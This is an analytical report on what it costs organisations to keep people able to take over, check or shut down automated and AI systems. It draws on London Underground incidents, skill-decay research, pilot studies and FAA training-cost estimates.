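# What it costs to keep human standby capacity alongside automated operation

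## What standby human capacity is and what its cost consists of

Standby human capacity is the people an organisation keeps able to take over, check or stop work that a machine normally does. Airlines keep pilots who can fly without the autopilot, and power companies keep control-room crews who can shut a reactor down by hand. Organisations that delegate work to AI systems have to decide whether to do something similar and how much to spend on it. The cost is hard to identify in a budget because these people often do other work as well, and much of the cost is part of the single salary they receive for all of it.

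On London's Jubilee line, for example, someone sits in every cab even though a computer can control the train's speed and stop it at the platform. The trains entered service with manual controls, and London Underground converted them between 2006 and 2008. *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the duties of this person, whom London Underground calls the train operator. The operator opens and closes the doors, checks the platform edge on monitors and presses two buttons at once, and about four seconds later the train moves off by itself. Between stations the operator watches the automatic system and the track.

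London Underground also pays to keep these operators able to drive manually. Assessors ride in the cab at intervals and may ask them to do so, according to RAIB's (2025) report on a passenger's death at Stratford station. Transport for London (TfL), the Underground's parent body, has about 3,500 train operators across all lines, including the manually driven Bakerloo line. TfL said in a letter to a coroner that putting all of them through a new course takes a year (*Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell*, 2026).

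### Manual, oversight and shutdown competence

Manual competence is the ability to do the work without the automated system, at a stated volume and quality. A Jubilee line operator has it if they can drive a train by hand from station to station and stop at the mark. The definition includes volume because a line that needs a hundred such operators and has ten can move a few trains but cannot run its service.

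Oversight competence is the ability to tell whether the automated system's output is right. For example, a train operator uses it to notice that a door has stayed open before the train leaves. Shutdown competence is the ability and the authority to stop the system safely and put the function into a stable state. On the Underground, this means applying the emergency brake, telling the controller and having the traction current cut. Authority matters as much as skill. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) argues that noticing a fault in an AI system has little value if nobody is allowed to pause it.

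A person can have one of these without the others. On 1 September 2018 a Jubilee line train ran from Finchley Road to West Hampstead with doors open at ten doorways and about 30 passengers aboard. Some doors had failed to open at the platform, and while trying to fix this, the operator threw a switch that bypassed the circuit meant to stop a train with open doors from moving. He then drove off without noticing the open doors. He had passed two assessments that year, both covering door operation, and had taken a course on door faults in January. RAIB thought that a sudden jump in workload, poor sleep or low blood sugar had probably influenced him, so the incident does not prove that he lacked a skill. But it shows that a good record at the normal task is weak evidence of whether someone will catch an error that occurs after a long idle stretch.

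At Stratford on 26 December 2023, a passenger fell onto the track, and four trains under automatic control ran through the place where he lay. Two of the four operators did not see him, and one took him for an inflatable doll. The remaining operator, though able to drive the train, saw what looked like a body, froze, and let the automatic system bring the train to its usual stop. The data recorder registered no use of the emergency brake. RAIB called reduced alertness under automatic operation only a possible underlying factor. It also found that London Underground's risk model gave operators a 58% chance of seeing a person on the track. London Underground was paying for operators who could step in, but RAIB found that none of the three risk assessments covering the Jubilee platforms listed an operator stopping the train as a safeguard.

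Experimental evidence from medicine separates these skills more clearly. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which Gaube and co-workers asked physicians to interpret chest X-rays with diagnostic advice beside them. Accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, whether the physicians believed it came from an AI system or a human expert, so being able to read an X-ray did not make them reliable judges of someone else's reading. The ability to shut a system down can also exist alone. Underground station staff learn to stop a train by waving both arms above their heads, but they need not know how to drive one.

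### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known argument on the subject, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is partly about whether people can check a process they no longer run. The paper, on process plants with examples from flight decks, starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which amount to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

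Taking over needs physical skill, which deteriorates without use, starting with timing. Experienced operators who have spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when they take over. They may make the process oscillate around its target without knowing whether the fault or their own control is the cause. Knowledge also becomes slower to retrieve when it is rarely used. The machine usually hands over when something is already wrong, so operators need more than average skill when they have less than average. They also lack the running picture of the plant that manual operators used to build by arriving fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift.

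Bainbridge also saw problems with having people monitor automation. Vigilance experiments had found that even motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the computer is used because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this an "impossible task".

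Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get practice on the job, but a plant that almost never fails has to pay for that practice separately. The cost may also appear late. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

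The paper is an argument that cites studies, but it gives no figure for how fast a skill fades or how much practice maintains it. It recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that suggestion is "laughable", practise on a simulator. Railway researchers Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich have since made a recommendation similar to the first, that drivers alternate between monitoring and manual driving during a shift. In an undated notice, *Retention of manual handling / operation skills on Automatic lines*, the transport union RMT reported that the Central line was the only Underground line with a process for letting operators drive by hand regularly, and that managers had just agreed to extend it to all automatic lines. The notice is the union's account of a meeting and does not cover what happened afterwards.

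More training may not always help. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make the problem worse to training and procedures. Hours of practice therefore measure what an organisation spends, but are only a rough guide to the competence it gets.

### Five parts of the cost

Initial qualification is the cost of bringing a person up to standard for the first time. Before automation, people gained much of their qualification by working beside experienced colleagues. After automation, the organisation has to pay for it separately, and again whenever a qualified person leaves.

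Recurrent training is training that staff repeat at fixed intervals to keep a qualification. Its main cost is the wages the employer pays them for time spent away from their ordinary work.

Equipment costs cover simulators and similar tools, their upkeep and their instructors. The amount depends heavily on the skill being taught. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a high-fidelity one can teach fast and accurate reactions. TfL used purpose-built simulators at Neasden to prepare drivers for the Jubilee line's move to automatic operation. More than half of the line's 370 drivers had trained on them when TfL published *Tube drivers test drive future of the Underground*.

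The cost of standby capacity includes extra people on the roster whom normal operation would not need. The last part of the cost is the output lost when people do work that the machine does better. For example, a train operator who drives by hand to stay in practice may run a little slower than the automatic system, which sets its timings to keep trains evenly spaced.

The yearly total is then:

**C = (N × Q ÷ T) + (N × h × w) + K + (X × 1,800 × w) + (m × d)**

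N is the number of people kept ready, Q is the cost of qualifying one of them, and T is the number of years that person stays. Each person trains for h hours a year at an hourly employment cost of w. K is the yearly cost of equipment. X is the number of extra full-time equivalents (FTE), with one FTE taken as 1,800 hours on duty a year. The last term multiplies the hours of manual work, m, by the value lost per hour, d.

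X should exclude the wage of anyone hired to cover the hours that others spend in training, because the training term already includes it.

The wage w may not fall when the job shrinks to watching a screen. Bainbridge observed that deskilled workers insist on high pay as the remaining symbol of their former status, so an estimate that assumes low wages for monitoring staff may be too low.

### One seat, staffed round the clock

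The extra-people term grows quickly when somebody must be present at every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so if each person works 1,800 hours a year, one permanently occupied seat takes 8,760 ÷ 1,800, or about 4.9 FTE. If one sixth of that working time goes to training, as happens when an organisation runs six crews and always has one of them in class, each person has 1,500 hours left for the seat. The seat then takes about 5.8 FTE, or about one more person than it would without training.

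The method is standard. A workbook that the US National Institute of Corrections uses to teach jail and prison staffing first calculates the net hours an employee is available in a year, then converts them into a "shift relief factor", the number of employees needed to cover each post. Most of the disagreement between estimates comes from those net hours. PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, has published a calculation for control rooms that divides a 364-day year among four crews, giving each person 2,184 hours, or 42 a week, before any allowance for leave, sickness or training. *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, by the staffing company Soon, allows for each country's working week, leave and sickness in 2026. Its estimates are a vendor's calculation rather than an official statistic, but the rounded figure of 4.9 people per post falls between its American and French cases.

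| Basis | Hours per person per year | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Four crews, no absences (PHMSA) | 2,184 | 4.0 |
| United States (Soon) | about 1,960 | 4.47 |
| 1,800 hours, no training | 1,800 | 4.9 |
| Austria (Soon) | 1,636 | 5.36 |
| 1,800 hours, one sixth in training | 1,500 | 5.8 |
| France (Soon) | about 1,424 | 6.15 |

All of this counts as standby cost only if the job exists solely for standby. A Jubilee line operator also works the doors and checks the platform, and London Underground would need someone for those tasks anyway. The standby cost there is the training and any extra pay for a driver's qualification.

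### Three degrees of readiness

The most expensive arrangement is to employ people only to stand by, such as a control-room operator who spends the shift watching a plant that runs itself. The seat calculation applies in full here. The organisation gets a response within seconds or minutes, though Bainbridge questioned how well people keep watch.

A cheaper arrangement uses people who hold another job and practise at intervals. Railways grade their automation partly by who takes over in a disruption. In a table of these grades from London Reconnections, a transport website, the driver takes over at grade 2 and an onboard attendant at grade 3. Naumann and Dreßler (2025) describe a "train attendant plus" for grade 3, who looks after an otherwise automatic train and, with additional training, could drive it manually from a tablet computer when something fails. Twenty such attendants each practising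 90 hours a year use 1,800 hours, or one FTE, compared with 4.9 FTEs for one permanent seat. However, the attendant's ordinary work stops when they have to take over.

The last possibility is to keep nobody in practice and rely on people who would have to be retrained. This costs next to nothing each year, but the organisation must spend money and time rebuilding the competence when it needs it again. TfL's year-long training cycle gives some sense of the time, though its trainees already held the qualification and the course already existed. Whether the yearly saving is worth the delay depends on how likely the organisation is to need the competence.

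An organisation can combine these within one function. It might keep someone on duty at all hours with the authority to stop a system, ask a few dozen staff in other jobs to practise the manual work, and accept that people would need retraining to handle the rest of the old volume. If stopping the system is simple and inexpensive, the person on duty may not be necessary. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for such processes and thought the difficult cases were those that must be stabilised instead, such as an aircraft in the air.

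### Two yardsticks

Pilots, reactor operators and office staff earn different wages and use very different equipment, so comparing their standby costs in money is misleading. Two ratios allow a better comparison. The share of paid time is the fraction of a person's 1,800 hours spent keeping a competence. It measures the burden on each person kept ready and can be calculated without wage data. The share of former payroll is the whole yearly cost, C, divided by what the function's staff cost before automation. It measures how much of the wage saving the organisation spends on standby capacity.

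Standby capacity can cost much more than the time people spend practising. Suppose a function employed 100 FTE before automation, and 20 people in other jobs now each practise for 90 hours a year. Practice takes 5% of their paid time and costs 1.0 FTE of pay. Initial qualification costs a quarter of a year's pay per person and lasts five years, which adds another 1.0 FTE a year. One full-time organiser adds 1.0, equipment 0.5 and lost output 0.5. The total is 4.0 FTE, or 4% of the former payroll, and practice accounts for a quarter of it. Staffing a single seat round the clock, with no training, would cost 4.9% of the former payroll.

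Standby cost as a share of former payroll can mislead when automation has made the function grow. If a machine now handles ten times the old volume, people who could do all of the old work can cover only a tenth of the present work, so spending 4% of former payroll on standby provides much less protection than it seems to. The share therefore needs to be reported with the volume of work, as the definition of manual competence already requires.

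## Experiments on how fast unused skills fade and how much practice keeps them

The cost of keeping a skill depends largely on how quickly it fades, because that determines how often people have to practise. In the cost formula, each person's yearly hours of training, h, equal the length of a session times the number of sessions a year. If a skill stays good enough for only a month rather than a year, people need twelve sessions a year instead of one, and the organisation pays for twelve times as many hours.

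Researchers call the fading of unused skills "skill decay". Some have measured it by teaching people a task, stopping all practice and testing them again later. Others have tested professionals who had handed part of their job to a machine.

### Training experiments

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled the results of 53 articles. In the typical experiment, people trained to a set standard, took a test, went without practice for days or months and took the test again. To compare very different tasks, Arthur and colleagues expressed each loss as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). An effect size of −1 means the average person has dropped to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training. The average across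 178 results was −0.95, which is large by the usual convention.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints these losses by length of disuse. Tatel also reran the analysis using only studies from the same era that tested motor skills, which are physical actions such as inserting a breathing tube. The table gives the effect sizes, with the number of results behind each in brackets. The rerun column covers tasks scored for accuracy.

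| Time without practice | All skills (1998 analysis) | Motor skills only (2023 rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

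In the 1998 column, people lose more after two weeks than after two months. Each row pools different tasks, so part of the difference between rows comes from which tasks people had learned. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only 14 come from gaps of more than six months. Arthur and colleagues wanted to fit a decay curve but gave up because the data were too lopsided.

They also found that, averaged over all gaps, people lost less on physical tasks requiring strength or coordination (−0.75) than on cognitive tasks such as problem solving (−1.15). The first row of the table shows a similar pattern. After a week, people had lost a full standard deviation across all skills but almost nothing on motor skills alone. Tatel thinks the 1998 losses were larger because many of those tasks also required people to remember facts.

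Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, because they counted rehearsal as practice. They mention an earlier meta-analysis in which mental rehearsal helped people retain both kinds of task, especially cognitive ones. The large cognitive losses therefore occurred in people who did not rehearse the work at all.

Tatel's main analysis adds newer research, much of it medical, for a total of 457 sources. The loss grows by about 0.08 standard deviations a month on tasks scored for accuracy and by 0.06 on tasks scored for speed. At that rate, someone who was average at the end of training would be at about the 16th percentile for accuracy after 9 to 12 months without practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article, reports the same monthly rates and also gives the loss as a share of what people had gained in training.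 Half the gain in accuracy disappeared after about 6.5 months and half the gain in speed after 13. The article also draws on 457 reports, so it almost certainly uses the same evidence and does not independently confirm Tatel's result.

These averages alone are not enough to set a training interval. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the non-chance variation between accuracy results. People also retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones. Of the 493 gaps in the data, 218 were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year, whereas a standby team may wait many years before it is first needed.

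The participants had also usually just learned the task, so these rates probably apply better to standby staff who learn the manual work on a course, such as the train attendants Naumann and Dreßler describe, than to people who did the job for twenty years before it was automated.

### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines into a simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours each. All reported considerable early training in flying by hand from the basic instruments. Only two still practised it even occasionally with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows the pilot what control inputs to make.

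In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. The study counted an error when a pilot strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots or from the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet. Flying arrivals by hand from the basic instruments, the pilots missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments, compared with 4 and 1 with full automation, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

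Pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand-flying. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the planned route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their careers. Almost all of them could still operate the beacon equipment, but seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

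Casner and colleagues then made instruments fail and disabled the system that normally warns of such failures. Nearly every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, while another altimeter in the cockpit was correct. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots triggered a stall warning, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

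Casner and colleagues could not measure how much the pilots had forgotten, because they tested each pilot once and had no record of how well the same people had done these tasks years earlier. Diagnosing a failed instrument may simply be harder than holding an altitude. Three of the 16 pilots did not report much early training with puzzling instrument readings, so some may never have had the skill.

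An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues summarise, avoids most of these problems. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' instrument scanning and control handling held up well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of completed steps and recognising abnormal situations. Together with the meta-analysis, this is good evidence that thinking skills fade faster than hand-flying skills, at least in people who learned to fly by hand thoroughly.

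Hand-flying still loses precision without practice. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) measured how far pilots strayed from the path that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who get little practice, flew less accurately than others. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues mention a 2010 study by Ebbatson and co-workers that related pilots' handling of the aircraft to their recent flying. It found that the pilots were rusty but made few errors that would matter in operation.

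These findings are consistent if pilots who stop practising become less exact before they become unsafe. A study that records small deviations would then find decay where one that counts only large errors finds little. But Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to fleets, so the long-haul group may have differed in other ways, such as age.

For a budget, this means that a long career does not replace recent practice, and that practicing only steering leaves out the skills that fade faster. Hand-flying while following the flight director's commands is cheap practice, and 11 of the 16 pilots did it at least sometimes, but Casner and colleagues thought it probably fell short even for maintaining instrument scanning.

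### Losing a skill and never learning it

The best-known evidence of skill decay caused by AI comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and co-workers of four Polish centres that brought an AI detection system into routine use. The study covered 1,443 examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small.

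The study is observational, and other things may have changed at the same centres over those months. For example, the doctors may have been busier, or the patients they examined without AI in the later period may have been at lower risk. Budzyń and co-workers adjusted for other factors and still found an association with AI, but they could adjust only for what they recorded.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill in the way people did in the training experiments, since they never stopped doing colonoscopies. They may have got used to the system pointing things out and looked less carefully without it. The difference affects the cost, because a habit of attention might return after a few unassisted sessions, while a lost skill would need retraining. Budzyń and co-workers' comparison ends after three months, too early to tell whether the rate recovered or kept falling.

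Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who did not yet have the skill, in a randomised experiment where programmers learned a software library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, report that the programmers who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. They describe a similar result from Bastani and co-workers (2025), in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after losing access scored below classmates who had never used one.

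Neither result measures decay, because the programmers and students had not yet acquired the skills they failed to show. Medical educators have separate terms for these cases. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) define deskilling as the decline of a skill through disuse, never-skilling as the failure to acquire a skill that should have formed, and mis-skilling as learning a flawed version that looks genuine. Mis-skilling is a particular problem for an organisation that relies on standby staff, because it may not discover the flaw until it needs them.

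Skill loss among existing staff raises h, their hours of practice, while a failure to train newcomers on the job raises Q, the cost of qualifying each person. In the earlier example of 20 standby staff, qualification comes to 90 paid hours per person per year. If newcomers no longer learn much on the job because AI does the work, and the course has to become twice as long, qualification takes another 90 hours per person per year, as many as each person spends on practice in that example.

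Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand-flying depends on pilots having mastered the skill early, and may not hold if airlines reduce initial training. An organisation that automates today may therefore get a misleadingly good result if it tests its current staff, who learned the work before it was automated.

### How much practice is enough

Occasional practice seems to prevent much of the loss. In about a tenth of the accuracy results that Tatel collected, people had a few chances to perform the task during the gap. Their monthly loss was 0.06 standard deviations smaller, a large difference given the average loss of 0.08. Practice had no clear benefit for tasks scored on speed. Tatel was comparing different studies and recorded only whether people had practised, so the benefit per hour of practice can't be calculated from his figures.

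Following what the machine does might also count as practice, and it would cost almost nothing. While the pilots flew, Casner and colleagues asked them every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who keep track of the computer's work retain the skill. But they tested only 16 people, once each, and it is equally possible that weaker pilots' minds wander more. Bainbridge also doubted that anyone can watch a reliable machine attentively for long.

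Refresher sessions do not always work. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, more hours of the same training would add little. Tatel cites a military study in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore tank crews' procedural knowledge.

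It is also uncertain how well any of these tests predict behaviour in an emergency. The train operator who froze at Stratford could have passed a test of stopping a train. Casner and colleagues did not tell the pilots about the failures in advance, but the pilots knew they were in a simulator and being watched.

Tatel's rates allow a rough estimate of the wage cost of practice for a group of 20 people. The estimate assumes eight-hour sessions and, optimistically, that each one fully restores the skill. Tatel's model predicts a loss in accuracy of about half a standard deviation after three months and nearly a full one after nine. If the organisation accepts the smaller loss, each person needs four sessions a year, or 32 hours, which is 1.8% of their paid time and takes 0.36 FTE across the group. If it accepts the larger loss, each person needs about 11 hours a year and the group 0.12 FTE.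 For thinking skills that fade within weeks, monthly sessions take 96 hours a year per person, or 5.3% of paid time, and 1.07 FTE across the group.

The highest of these figures is about nine times the lowest, so the training budget depends a lot on how fast skills fade. But even monthly practice for 20 people takes less than a quarter of the 4.9 FTE needed to staff one seat around the clock.

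## Airline pilots: estimates for recurrent training and the second pilot

Airline pilots are a useful benchmark because regulators decide how often they must practise and publish estimates of what the practice costs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must weigh the costs and benefits of a major new rule before imposing it, and its estimates provide values for the training and equipment terms of the cost formula. Airlines also pay for a second pilot on every flight. Aircraft manufacturers think one pilot could manage the cruise alone, so part of the second pilot's salary is also a standby cost, and that part is much larger than the cost of training.

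### A pilot's training year

According to the FAA's *Labor Cost Factors*, a guide to estimating the cost of aviation rules, airline pilots attend recurrent training twice a year. Each visit lasts one to three days and includes at least one simulator session. Once a year they also have a line check on one or two flights in the aircraft. In a 2013 rule on pilot training, the FAA described first officers (co-pilots) as training every 12 months and captains every six.

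Recurrent training of two to six days a year takes 16 to 48 hours, or 0.9% to 2.7% of paid time. The experiments on skill decay suggested 32 hours for people who practise every three months, which is within that range. A first officer who trains only once a year spends half as much time.

Some of the yearly training is ground school, in which pilots study procedures and aircraft systems without flying. The FAA lets pilots do all of their ground school by distance learning, so it does not have to involve travel or extra days at a training centre.

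A US airline pilot must also have made three take-offs and three landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days, and can make up missing ones in an approved simulator. Short-haul pilots usually meet this requirement through their normal work at no extra cost, but long-haul pilots, who land much less often, may need simulator time. The rule maintains take-off and landing skills but does little for navigating without the flight computer or diagnosing failed instruments, the tasks that gave the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment the most trouble.

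### What a day of training costs

In 2013 the FAA priced a simulator at $500 an hour, including maintenance and the training facility but not the instructor. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a lobby group, objected to a separate FAA rule on qualifying new airline pilots. It said the University of North Dakota had been quoted $8 million for a simulator and would have to charge students $1,000 an hour, according to the aviation news publication AIN (2013). That price excluded the building and the staff to run it.

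AOPA had a reason to quote a high price, but both figures could be right, because the hourly cost depends on how much the owner uses the simulator. An $8 million simulator that lasts 20 years costs $400,000 a year. The purchase alone therefore costs $500 an hour for a university that uses it 800 hours a year, and $80 an hour for an airline that uses it 5,000 hours. An organisation with few standby staff may therefore pay more per person for the same equipment, unless it can rent time on someone else's.

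For a rough estimate of the full cost of a training day, suppose a pilot costs the airline $180,000 a year, or $100 an hour, and an instructor costs the same per hour. A captain and a first officer share a four-hour simulator session, which airlines told the FAA is the standard length.

| Part of one training day | Cost per pilot |
|---|---|
| Pilot's pay for eight hours | $800 |
| Half of the simulator session, at $500 an hour | $1,000 |
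| Half of the instructor's four hours | $200 |
| Total | $2,000 |

Two to six such days a year cost $4,000 to $12,000, or 2.2% to 6.7% of what the pilot costs the airline. The top of the range is probably too high, since some training days include no simulator session, but the estimate leaves out hotels and travel. The pilot's own time is only 40% of the total.

Business jet operators appear to pay more. The FAA's guide puts average training costs at $24,627 per crew member in 2018 dollars, compared with $6,000 for single-engine turbine helicopters. It describes both figures as the cost of staying qualified on a specific aircraft type, but then compares the jet figure with the price of a first qualification, so the $24,627 may not cover only recurrent training.

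Only part of this training cost is due to automation. Pilots would need to practise engine failures and emergency descents even if they flew every minute by hand. The 2013 rule gives a better idea of what it costs to add manual practice, because it added specific exercises to existing training.

### Qualifying one more pilot

Before recurrent training begins, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification to fly a specific type of aircraft. The FAA's guide estimates that the course takes 23 to 25 days and costs $40,000 to $50,000. A survey by the airlines' trade association gave an average of $23,384 in 1995, or about $39,000 in 2018 dollars. The two estimates are close, although the association was commenting on a proposed rule about duty hours and had an interest in a high figure.

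The FAA assumes that 5% of an airline's pilots leave each year, which implies that they stay for about 20 years on average. A $45,000 course spread over 20 years costs $2,250 a year, less than the lowest estimate of recurrent training above.

Hiring one pilot can lead to several training courses. Airlines usually promote pilots by seniority, so a vacancy for a captain on the largest aircraft goes to someone already flying a smaller one, whose job then needs filling too. The FAA's guide gives the example of an airline with 2,000 pilots that needs 2% more. It hires 40 people, but the number of courses depends on how many aircraft types it flies.

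| Aircraft types in the fleet | New pilots | Training courses | Cost per new pilot at $45,000 a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | $67,500 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | $112,500 |
| 4 | 40 | 180 | $202,500 |

The last column is an upper estimate, because a first officer who becomes a captain on the same aircraft type needs a shorter course. Still, it shows that Q, the cost of qualifying one person, depends on how an organisation fills its jobs. A company that draws its standby staff from its most experienced employees also has to train their replacements.

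### What the 2013 rule added

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Neither pilot had noticed the speed falling. The captain pulled the column back instead of pushing it forward, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing everyone aboard and one person on the ground.

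In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require training in stalls and upsets, situations where an aircraft has departed from its intended attitude or speed. The FAA issued the rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, in 2013. It requires pilots to practise recovering from stalls, upsets and bounced landings. They must also practise flying by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and on instrument arrivals and departures.

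These exercises cover flying without airspeed readings, one of the weaknesses that Casner and colleagues found. They don't cover another, which was navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

Recurrent training grew by 30 minutes of ground school and, by the FAA's estimate, 30 to 45 minutes in the simulator, a total of 60 to 75 minutes each time, about 0.07% of a working year. Pilots new to an airline got two more hours of ground school and 90 to 135 minutes in the simulator. The rule requires a simulator of at least Level C, the second-highest grade, because lower grades reproduce an aircraft's movements less fully.

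The FAA got its simulator times from a June 2012 trial in which two of its own pilots, both current on the Airbus A330, went through the exercises in an A330 simulator. Airlines and the largest pilots' union had already complained that the FAA underestimated the time needed for an earlier version of the proposal. One practised crew is weak evidence of how long an average crew needs, especially when some pilots have to repeat an exercise.

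### The yearly cost per pilot

HeliHub (2013), a helicopter news site, reported that the FAA expected its final pilot training rule to cost $274.1 million to $353.7 million from 2019 to 2028, in 2012 dollars. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* put the estimated benefits at $689 million, nearly twice the highest cost estimate.

The FAA (2013) estimated that the rule would cost $323.1 million if simulator time cost $550 an hour, and $332.4 million at $600. The $9.3 million difference implies about 186,000 simulator hours over the decade, or 18,600 a year. At the FAA's main price of $500, the total would be about $314 million, the midpoint of the published range.

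If two pilots share a 30- to 45-minute session once a year, 18,600 simulator hours are enough for about 50,000 to 74,000 pilots. The rule costs about $31.4 million a year, or roughly $420 to $630 per pilot, which is 0.2% to 0.4% of the $180,000 assumed above. The actual headcount could be lower because new pilots use some of the hours, or higher because pilots have to practise some exercises less than once a year. For example, the FAA set the interval for bounced landings at 36 months.

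Simulator rental comes to about $93 million over the decade, or 30% of the total. The rest pays for pilots' and instructors' time, ground school and paperwork. The FAA also estimated that training due to staff turnover and growth would cost $51.6 million to $69.1 million. If those figures cover the same ten years, nearly a fifth of the cost comes from bringing newcomers up to the new standard.

The airlines thought the FAA's cost estimate for the extra minutes was too low. They book simulators in four-hour blocks, so if 45 more minutes do not fit into an existing block, the airline has to pay for another one. At $500 an hour, that costs $2,000 per crew, compared with $375 for the 45 minutes alone. The FAA replied that airlines had five years to change their schedules and renegotiate contracts. It also left out travel costs because it expected the exercises to fit into existing training days.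 When it added an extra day of travel as a test, the benefits still exceeded the costs.

The airlines' objection also applies to other kinds of standby training. Adding a little training to a session that people already attend costs little, but an organisation with no recurrent training for a function would pay much more than the cost of the FAA's extra hour to start it.

### Eleven accidents in 22 years

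The FAA based its estimate of benefits on 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009. For each, it used the causes identified by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, to score how likely the new training would have been to prevent or mitigate the accident. It adjusted the scores for other new rules that might have prevented the same accidents. It also put a money value on the deaths, injuries and other losses, and assumed that similar accidents would continue at the same rate.

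Several airlines objected to the 22-year window, arguing that accident rates had fallen dramatically and that the FAA should count only the last ten years. They also wanted more credit for improvements already in place, such as better terrain warnings, and some wanted to exclude accidents at airlines that had since closed or merged.

When the FAA used a ten-year window of accidents, the estimated benefits rose by about 17%. A shorter window contains fewer accidents, but the FAA also divides them by fewer years. The increase probably depends largely on American Airlines flight 587, which crashed in New York in November 2001, killing 265 people. That crash would fall inside a window covering the most recent ten years, while USAir flight 427, which killed 132 people in 1994, would fall outside it.

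The airlines were right that a falling accident rate makes the past a poor guide, but the shorter window did not help their case. The FAA answered them partly by listing the accidents that occurred between 2001 and 2010, including 26 that the NTSB classed as major. The list shows that there were still accidents to prevent, but gives little indication of how many this training would prevent. Because the data contain so few large accidents, including or excluding one can change the estimate a lot.

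Southwest Airlines reviewed the 28 NTSB recommendations behind the earlier proposal and concluded that at most four accidents involved the pilots' actions in flight, and that the NTSB had not named inadequate training as the probable cause of any of them. The FAA did a new analysis for the final rule, which was narrower and cited seven recommendations.

Flight 587 also shows that training can do harm, which the cost per hour doesn't reflect. The first officer reacted to turbulence from another aircraft with such large rudder movements that the tail fin broke off. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in American's own upset training could have given him an exaggerated idea of the effects of such turbulence. The design of the rudder system also contributed. To help prevent a repeat, the 2013 rule requires simulator instructors to learn where the simulator stops being realistic.

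At a cost of $314 million, the rule would pay for itself even if it delivered only 46% of the benefits that the FAA expected. If each life saved is worth $9 million, the rule has to save about 35 lives in ten years. The crash of Comair flight 5191 in Kentucky, which the FAA also counted, killed 49 people in 2006. Preventing a crash of that size would be worth about $440 million, so the training justifies its yearly cost of $31.4 million if it prevents one such crash every 14 years, which is a chance of about 7% a year across all US airlines.

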